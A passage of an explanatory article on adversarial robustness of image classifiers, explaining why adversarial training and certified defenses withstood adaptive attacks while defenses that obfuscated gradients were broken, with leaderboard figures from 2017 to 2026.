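# Why adversarial training withstood adaptive attacks when most other defenses fell

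## Adversarial examples, attacks and the two kinds of defense that lasted

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that had recognised the photograph will put it in another class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found tiny changes that made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label many different pictures "ostrich". They also tested handwritten digits. When they added random noise until the digits were barely readable, the model still classified about half of them correctly, but much smaller changes, chosen deliberately, reduced accuracy to zero.

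Researchers have since published many defenses, and others have broken most of them, often soon after publication. Two kinds have held up much better. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made against that same network. Certified methods provide a mathematical proof that no small change to a given input can alter the model's answer. Whether a defense has held up depends on what its designers claimed, and stating those claims exactly requires a few terms.

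### What the attacker may do

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defense, because nobody could test the defense's claims without one. An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can fool any classifier, so the threat model has to limit how the attacker may change the image. In most work on image classifiers, the attacker wants any wrong answer, though some attacks aim for a particular wrong class.

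Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may add a perturbation δ to the photograph x as long as the size of δ stays within a budget ε (epsilon). Researchers usually measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

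$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The usual test on CIFAR-10 sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8 out of 255, so an attacker can raise or lower all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, each by up to 8, or about 3% of the scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, adopted this budget along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, measured after rescaling the pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 budget permits a different set of images, because an attacker can change every number equally by only about 2 out of 255, or change a single number by as much as 127.

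Keeping ε small is meant to ensure that the correct label stays the same for every permitted image, so any changed answer is a mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to respect a norm. They still defend the budgets because they are well-defined and set a minimum standard, since a model that fails under a tiny ℓ∞ change will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

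The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the architecture, the trained weights and how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer assumes that the enemy knows the whole mechanism and relies only on a small, replaceable secret such as a key. If the defense includes random steps, the attacker knows the distribution but not the particular draw.

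Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. If even one of the astronomically many allowed perturbations succeeds, the image counts as an error. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images.

### How an attack searches

The loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ classifies an image x whose correct class is y. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the image's 3,072 numbers would increase the loss.

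The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses that information once:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every input value by the full budget ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned from linear models, where this perturbation shifts the output by εmn if the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. The shift in the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays tiny. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly.

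Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only close to the starting image. Across a budget of 8 the best direction at the outset may stop being the best one halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

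$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

α is the step size, 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection. In each step, the attacker moves every pixel value by α in the direction that currently raises the loss. The projection then replaces the result with the nearest allowed image. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel value. With a budget of 8, a value that started at 100 and has reached 109 is set back to 108. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for any norm. Under ℓ2, the attacker follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget.

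PGD usually begins at a random point inside the allowed region. A random restart runs the attack again from another such point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run fools the network. Restarts help because a single run can get stuck at a point that doesn't fool the network. On Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, a 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 91.8%, and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%.

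FGSM and PGD both need a gradient that points in a useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" to describe defenses whose design leaves the gradient missing, random or misleading while the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who suspects this can switch to a gradient-free attack, which relies only on the model's outputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used one that changes the image slightly in random directions and uses the differences in the model's scores to estimate which direction to move in.

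### What makes an attack adaptive

Existing attacks were built for older models, so a new defense may defeat them by accident. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model.

Uesato and colleagues tested a detector built on PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is, on the theory that adversarial examples look improbable. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that ordinary PGD produced. They then kept the same search algorithm but added a term to its objective that favoured images to which PixelCNN assigned a high probability. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples.

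Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied with adaptive attacks, but report that no single strategy would have worked on every one. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried. An adaptive attack must stay within the limits of the defense's claim. If a defense claims robustness to ℓ2 changes below some size, Carlini and colleagues do not count adversarial examples with larger changes as a break, though these may be worth knowing about.

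### The two kinds of defense

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide defenses into empirical ones, which appear to resist known attacks, and certified ones, which carry a proof. They name adversarial training as the most successful of the empirical kind. It is a short loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
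2. Attack each image, using the network's current weights, usually with a few steps of PGD from a random start. This is the inner attack.
3. Update the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network.

Because the weights change after every batch, adversarial training has to generate new adversarial examples for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, using FGSM as the attack and giving unaltered images half the weight in the training objective. On handwritten digits, their network's error rate against FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and trained only on the attacked images, which amounts to minimising the loss on the worst permitted input. For CIFAR-10, their attack took seven steps of size 2 within the budget of 8. Each step needs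 a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. The trained network is an ordinary classifier with no filter, detector or randomness attached.

A certified method outputs a prediction together with a proof that the prediction stays the same throughout a stated region around the input, often an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the prediction is correct and the proof covers the whole perturbation budget. Exact methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks beyond moderate size. Conservative methods scale better, but they either prove that no harmful perturbation exists or give no answer, and may give none even when the input is safe. Cohen and colleagues' own method, randomized smoothing,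 takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image and derives a safe ℓ2 radius from the size of the majority. Its guarantee holds with a probability that the user can set as close to 1 as desired. Carlini and colleagues point out that certified test scores are limited in general because a proof about particular images doesn't cover new ones.

### What it means to withstand an attack

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of practical size. Under norm budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so in general no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore approach the true value from two sides. If an attack finds an adversarial example, it has settled the matter for that image. If it finds none, a better attack still might. Accuracy under attack is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower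 bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

A network's accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on its true robustness, and stronger attacks give a better estimate. Mądry and colleagues' wider CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Uesato and colleagues call the remaining gap obscurity, the difference between a model's loss on the worst permitted inputs and its loss on the inputs that an attack finds. An effective defense and an ineffective one can get the same score against a weak attack. To tighten the bound, evaluators run several attacks and count an image as correct only if it survives them all. Croce and colleagues do this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of them gradient-free, each run only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

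Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. Adversarial training has never met the defender's standard. It withstood adaptive attacks in the weaker sense that later attackers who knew the defense and tried to break it lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy only a little. This does not imply high robustness, since Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly but misclassified nearly half of those under twenty-step PGD. For certified methods, a correct proof sets a floor on robust accuracy that no attack can lower. An adversarial example inside a certified region would reveal an error in the proof or the code, apart from the small chance of failure that methods such as smoothing explicitly allow.

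This is still the accepted view. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training as empirically robust and randomized smoothing as provably robust, but describes serious limitations of both. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models. The radii that smoothing can certify are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice.

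There are four main explanations for why later attacks reduced the measured robustness of these two kinds of defense so little, when they removed nearly all of it from most others. Adversarial training leaves the network's gradients usable, so its designers' own attacks were already close to the best available, and later attacks could improve on them very little. It also optimises directly for the worst case, and so removes adversarial examples that other defenses only made harder to find. Certified methods rest on proofs, and no attack can refute a correct proof. The sceptical explanation is that the defenses that lasted claimed little, that their designers had attacked them hard before publishing, and that we are picking out, in hindsight, whichever defenses happened to last.

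## How far the reported numbers moved, 2017 to 2026

In the summer of 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited the public to attack two adversarially trained networks. One classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. Attackers submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers ran the network on them and posted its accuracy. Each network therefore has a series of scores in which only the attack changes.

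For the first few months the organisers kept the weights secret, so attackers had to build their images on other networks and hope the images would also fool the secret one. On CIFAR-10, images made by running PGD on a public network that the organisers had trained the same way left the secret network 63.39% accurate. After the organisers released the weights in December 2017, 20 steps of PGD run on the network itself left it 47.04% accurate, about 16 points lower. No later attack on either network came close to lowering accuracy by another 16 points.

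### The MNIST network

The organisers opened the white-box leaderboard for MNIST in November 2017 with results of their own, and outside researchers added to it until August 2021. The main entries are:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | FGSM, one step | 96.36% |
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on the gap between two class scores | 88.85% |
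| Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| Jan 2019 | Interval Attack | 88.59% |
| Jan 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% |
| Feb 2019 | Interval Attack, second entry | 88.42% |
| Aug 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| Oct 2019 | Gradient attack with quantized gradients | 88.32% |
| Jan 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | 88.13% |
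| Feb 2020 | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% |
| Oct 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

Most of the drop in accuracy happened on the first day. Going from one FGSM step to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and repeating the PGD run from 50 random starts lowered it by another 2.9. The next twelve entries, over nearly four years, lowered it by a total of 1.6 points, or 162 of the 10,000 digits. The organisers stopped taking submissions in May 2022, so 88.00% is the leaderboard's final figure.

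Much of that 1.6 points didn't require a new idea either. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, took ordinary PGD and searched for better step sizes, loss functions and update rules. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, the same amount of computation as the 2017 entry, they reached 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, which takes 360 times as many gradient computations per image, they reached 88.21%, accounting for 1.4 of the 1.6 points. They say restarts help because this particular network's outputs are far from linear near the test digits, so a single run easily gets stuck.

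(The leaderboard dates the 88.06% entry to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. It almost certainly belongs to 2020, because Gowal and colleagues still gave 88.42% as the record to beat in 2019.)

### The CIFAR-10 network

The CIFAR-10 target is easy to confuse with the network in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper. The paper's wider network scored 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, while the challenge network scored 47.04% against the same number of steps. The two also differ slightly on unaltered images, at 87.3% and 87.14%. Later evaluations use the challenge network, even where they cite the paper, so 47.04% is the right starting point for measuring how much later attacks achieved. Its scores fell as follows:

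| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017 | FGSM, one step | 55.55% |
| Dec 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, one run | 47.04% |
| Aug 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | FAB | 44.51% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted, combined with ordinary PGD | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | 44.00% |

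Moving from FGSM to PGD lowered the accuracy by 8.5 points, and ten restarts lowered it by another 1.8. All the new attacks since then have together lowered it by a further 1.2 points.

MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues proposed, fixes a fault in ordinary PGD. An untargeted attack tends to push the image towards whichever wrong class is closest at the time. If that class can't overtake the correct one anywhere inside the budget, the run fails even when a different class was within reach. MultiTargeted does a separate run for each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues prove that if a classifier with C classes is linear throughout the allowed region, C − 1 runs always find an adversarial example when one exists. They also found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, though not linear, come close to it around the test images. On the public network that the organisers had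 trained in the same way as the secret one, a single run per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) changed how the attack chooses its starting points. Two random starts can lie far apart in pixel values and still produce nearly the same class scores, so random restarts explore less than they appear to. Before each run, the paper's method picks a random direction in the space of class scores and takes two gradient steps that push the scores as far as possible in that direction. These starting points were about 15 times as spread out in the scores as ordinary random ones. With 20 restarts and the same computation, accuracy under PGD was 46.06% with random starts and 44.45% with the new ones. A tuned version lowered it to 44.00%, with about one-fiftieth of the gradient computations that Gowal and colleagues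 had used.

The newer attacks were mostly an improvement in speed. Gowal and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, which reduced the network's accuracy to 44.51%, half a point above the best attack's result.

### One attack for everybody's models

Other defenses lost far more accuracy over the same years. In Athalye and colleagues' table of defenses from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, most kept between 0 and 9% accuracy, while adversarial training kept 47%. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied. Both groups used adaptive attacks, which makes the results harder to compare. Some of the difference may come from how much effort the attackers put into each defense.

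Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that difference by running AutoAttack with the same settings on every model. It has four parts:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the loss that most classifiers train on. APGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it goes back to the best image found so far.
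2. APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and then checks whether it fits inside the budget.
4. Square Attack, the gradient-free part. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

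The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail for a trivial reason. A network turns its raw class scores, the logits, into probabilities. If the logits are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the computed gradient becomes exactly zero, although the network is no harder to fool. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another:

$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{b-a}{h-t}.$$

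Here a is the logit of the correct class, b is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and h and t are the highest and third-highest logits of all. If the correct class has a logit of 12, the runner-up 9 and the third class 2, the loss is −3/10, and multiplying every logit by a thousand doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the image is misclassified. On one CIFAR-10 network from 2019, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of APGD and 41.16% under the DLR version.

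Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers, and compared each model's accuracy with what its designers had reported. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49. It dropped by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for 8 of those. They also tested nine models whose predictions involve randomness, and seven of these lost more than 10 points.

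The drops varied widely. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8, the ten that ended up most robust lost at most 4.6 points, with a median loss of 3.0. Croce and Hein note that the most robust defenses all rely on variations or fine-tuning of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The challenge network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, within four images of the results from MultiTargeted and the output-diversified starts. At the bottom of the list, three models fell from reported accuracies of 32.32%, 15.5% and 31.4% to 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

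The bottom and the top of that list sometimes came from the same paper. One group proposed a new training loss and published models with and without adversarial training added. The version with it fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, close to the plain adversarially trained network. The version without it is the one that fell from 31.4% to zero. Adding adversarial training did not guarantee robustness, however. Croce and Hein tested another defense both ways, at a smaller budget, and the two versions ended at 1.02% and 0.00%. Five models whose designers had altered the adversarial training procedure itself lost between 23 and 40 points but kept 27 to 37%.

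Models also tended to lose less accuracy under AutoAttack when their designers had attacked them harder. The only model that AutoAttack did not push below its reported figure was an adversarially trained variant that its designers had tested with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack left 52.84%. The challenge network's comparison figure of 47.04% came from a single 20-step run, so its 3-point drop is mostly due to a weak first test. The MNIST network's starting figure of 89.62% came from a much more thorough test, and AutoAttack lowered it by only 1.1 points, to 88.50%.

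That 88.50% is still half a point above the accuracy left by the best attack on the MNIST leaderboard, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses rather than the strongest possible attack. The strongest of its four attacks also differed between the two challenge networks. On CIFAR-10, the three gradient-based attacks each left accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%, while Square Attack left 53.10%. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest at 88.56%, and the best gradient-based attack left 90.57%. On the MNIST network, gradients lead to the worst case only with a great many restarts, so they don't lead straight to it on every adversarially trained network.

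The true robust accuracy of the most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison is known almost exactly, because the model was trained with a method that makes its robustness provable. The proof guarantees at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack left 93.96%, so no future attack can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points.

### The 2021 competition

In 2021, Tsinghua University and Alibaba ran a contest that put many more attackers on the problem. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 1,600 teams and over 2,500 submissions. The organisers used only adversarially trained models as targets, partly because these were the strongest defenses available and partly because their gradients can always be computed. The results therefore show how much room was left for better attacks on adversarial training, but not how other defenses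 would have fared.

Teams first attacked 15 models that they could study, 13 trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best 100 teams then attacked 15 more models that the organisers kept secret, and the best 20 had their attacks scored on 10,000 images from each collection. The score was the average share of images that the models misclassified. Each attack had to average fewer than 100 gradient computations per image.

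The winning attack scored 51.104, so the models still classified about 49% of the attacked images correctly. The sixth-placed attack scored 50.887. One of the leading teams explained that the scores were so close because good attacks differed only on about a tenth of the images. When the team ran PGD on the models, about half of the images were easy to break and about 40% were almost impossible to break. The winning team built on Tashiro and colleagues' output-diversified starts, with a decaying step size and a rule for giving up on images that looked too hard.

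The contest tested efficiency more than how low the accuracy could go. It limited teams to 100 gradients, whereas Gowal and colleagues had used 1.8 million per image on the MNIST network. The secret second set also meant that teams needed attacks that worked on any model, while an adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defense. It's still informative that so many teams competing for a ranking ended up with refinements of PGD and scores a fifth of a point apart.

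### Weaker claims and better networks

All the figures so far describe what happened to individual networks after they were published. Separately, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2017 to 74% now because people have trained better networks. Someone who confuses the two kinds of change might conclude that attacks have become weaker, or that the 2017 network was better than people thought.

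RobustBench allows a cleaner comparison, since it scores old and new networks with the same attack. In its standings of April 2026, the challenge network was in 79th place, still with 44.04% accuracy under attack. The top network, from 2024, had 73.71%, almost 30 points higher, and also classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. This gain from better training was much larger than the 3 points the challenge network had lost to attacks.

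TRADES, a variant of adversarial training published in 2019, scores 53.08%. In the same year, a network trained with additional unlabelled photographs reached 59.53%. A much larger network reached 65.87% in 2020, again with extra data. By 2023 researchers were adding 50 million artificially generated images and had reached 70.69%, and the current leader used 300 million. Some of the improvement needed no extra images. One network with the same architecture as the challenge network scores 58.04% without outside or generated data.

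The leading entries still build on adversarial training. The second-placed model adds an extra operation to the adversarially trained leader, and several others in the top ten combine an adversarially trained network with something else. A handful of defenses from 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of the table, scoring at or just above zero under attack. Next to them is an undefended network that scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

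Beside each model's AutoAttack score, RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy demonstrated by any attack. For most models the two figures are the same, which may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack. For eleven adversarially trained networks, the designers also ran MultiTargeted, which lowered the scores by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. Scores fell further for models with added components. A network with an added module based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attacked with images made for the adversarially trained network underneath. The largest drop was in a 2020 defense that replaced the network's activation functions with discontinuous ones. Its designers had reported 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and a longer run of Square Attack combined with one run of APGD lowered it to 7.40%.

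## First explanation: adversarial training does not hide its gradients

The defense with discontinuous activation functions, which fell furthest on RobustBench, had gradients that were of little use to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues had described this kind of failure two years earlier. They examined nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven made gradients useless by design. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They could not lower the published figures for the remaining two, both of which train the network on adversarial examples.

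Earlier researchers had used "gradient masking" for any defense that lacks gradients useful for making adversarial examples. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, for instance by learning weights that make them point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for defenses that necessarily mask gradients by construction, whether or not the designer intended it.

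### Three ways to lose the gradient

They sort these defenses into three kinds, a division that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still uses.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some operation in the defense has no useful derivative or because rounding errors spoil the calculation. Guo and colleagues (2018) defended ImageNet classifiers by altering each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or rounding its pixel values to fewer levels. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative of rounding is zero except where the rounded value jumps, and there it is undefined. PGD therefore has no direction to move in.

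Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the way forward, from image to class scores, and substitutes a smooth approximation only on the way back, when computing the gradient. A cleaning step g is supposed to return an image close to the one it received, so the simplest approximation treats it as if it did nothing:

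$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Here f is the classifier and x̂ is the attacker's current image. The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it to change the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still finds an adversarial example. The strongest of Guo and colleagues' defenses kept over 60% accuracy under its designers' attacks. Its accuracy fell to 0% under the new attacks, which used BPDA and, where the cleaning step was also random, the averaging method described next.

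Stochastic gradients change from one query to the next because the defense is random. Xie and colleagues (2018) resized each image from 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330, then randomly padded it with zeros to 331. An attack that uses the gradient from one draw may fool the network on that draw but fail on the next. They tested an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally gotten right. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible.

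It turned out to be cheap. Expectation over transformation (EOT) draws fresh random transformations t at every step and averages their gradients, which is legitimate because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

Random resizing has about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but the attacker only needs to average over a large enough sample of them. EOT lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong in all ten draws. Against another defense, which switches off neurons at random, ten draws per step gave useful gradients and accuracy fell to 0%.

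Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies. Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a handwritten digit. The defense searches for the list whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture. To differentiate through the search, an attacker has to multiply the derivatives of every pass through the loop, and such long products tend to shrink toward zero or grow without limit.

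Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker searches over the generator's own inputs for a picture that looks like the original digit but that the classifier gets wrong. Since the generator can produce this picture exactly, a perfect search would return it unchanged and the classifier would fail. Athalye and colleagues did find such pictures, but Defense-GAN's actual search does not reliably return them unchanged. They used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of the digits, so Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defenses that they broke only partially.

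### Why this would protect adversarial training

These defenses blocked the usual way of finding adversarial examples but left the examples in place, so a better search found them again. This also explains why accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9% for most of the broken defenses, about the same as for a network with no defense.

Adversarial training produces an ordinary classifier whose gradients an attacker can use directly. The network has no rounding step for BPDA to replace, no loop to bypass and no randomness for EOT to average over. An attacker who knows everything about the defense therefore ends up running something very like PGD, which the designers had already run before they published. From there, the attacker can only improve the search with more restarts, better starting points or another loss function. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, these improvements have lowered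 its accuracy under attack by 3 points since 2017.

Athalye and colleagues state their conclusion more cautiously, saying they "believe" that adversarial training does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their first reason is that their gradient-based attacks succeeded on some images, though not on enough to contradict the published figures. Their second is that Mądry and colleagues had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting obfuscated gradients.

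### The five warning signs

The checks look for five kinds of result that should not occur if an attack is working properly. Most of the evidence for adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained two networks with the same wide architecture on CIFAR-10, one on ordinary photographs and one on PGD examples. They attacked both with a budget of 8, and also trained a copy of each network from a different random start. Adversarial examples made on the copy show how well the original network withstands an attacker who has no access to its gradients.

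| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy trained on PGD examples | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy with ordinary training | 0.0% | 86.0% |

The figures are the accuracy left after each attack. The PGD-trained network does as follows on the five signs:

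1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack ought to be stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Here accuracy falls from FGSM to seven steps of PGD and again from seven steps to twenty, which is the right order.

2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker who can see the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, and more. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself leave 50.0%, while the same attack on a copy leaves 64.2% or 86.0%, depending on how the copy was trained. Gradient-free attacks give the same answer on other adversarially trained networks. Uesato and colleagues trained one that kept 47% under PGD and 51% under their gradient-free attack, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

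3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success. An attacker who can move every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, and no classifier can recognise that. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), who had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained ImageNet network that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues published with *Robustness (Python Library)* shows what should happen. They trained it at a budget of 4 out of 255, and at 16 out of 255 it was right on only 1.53% of images.

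4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Brute-force guessing should never do better than following a gradient. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. They also found that the loss at the points PGD reached was much higher than at random points nearby.

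5. A larger budget does not produce more successes. Athalye and colleagues give more than 70% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015 (about 4 out of 255) and 47% at 0.031 (about 8). Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network falls from 62.42% on unaltered images to 33.58% at a budget of 4, 13.13% at 8 and 1.53% at 16.

The evidence is strongest for the first two signs, because Mądry and colleagues measured both on the full CIFAR-10 test set. It is weaker for the fourth, because the 100,000 restarts covered only a few images. The gradient-free results help here because they address the same concern with a different kind of search. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a similar test on a stronger network, trained with 200,000 extra unlabelled images. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 61.1%, and a gradient-free attack with 8,192 samples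 per step reduced it to 64.9%. On most images the two attacks ended at similar loss values, and the gradient-free one rarely did better.

Athalye and colleagues say that the five checks may not catch every case of hidden gradients, so passing them all does not prove that a network's gradients are sound. The adversarially trained MNIST network passes less cleanly than the CIFAR-10 one, as the gradient-free Square Attack was the most effective attack on it.

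### Adding an obstacle to adversarial training

If the explanation is right, putting an obfuscating component in front of an adversarially trained network should raise the reported accuracy without making the network more robust. Two of the ICLR defenses allow this comparison because their designers or attackers tested them both alone and with adversarial training.

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of binary digits, one per threshold. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. Goodfellow, a co-author, had argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly, and the encoding was meant to break that linearity.

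Ordinary PGD cannot work on such inputs, so the designers built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used seven steps of it as the inner attack in adversarial training. They reported that CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00%, the previous best, to 79.16%.

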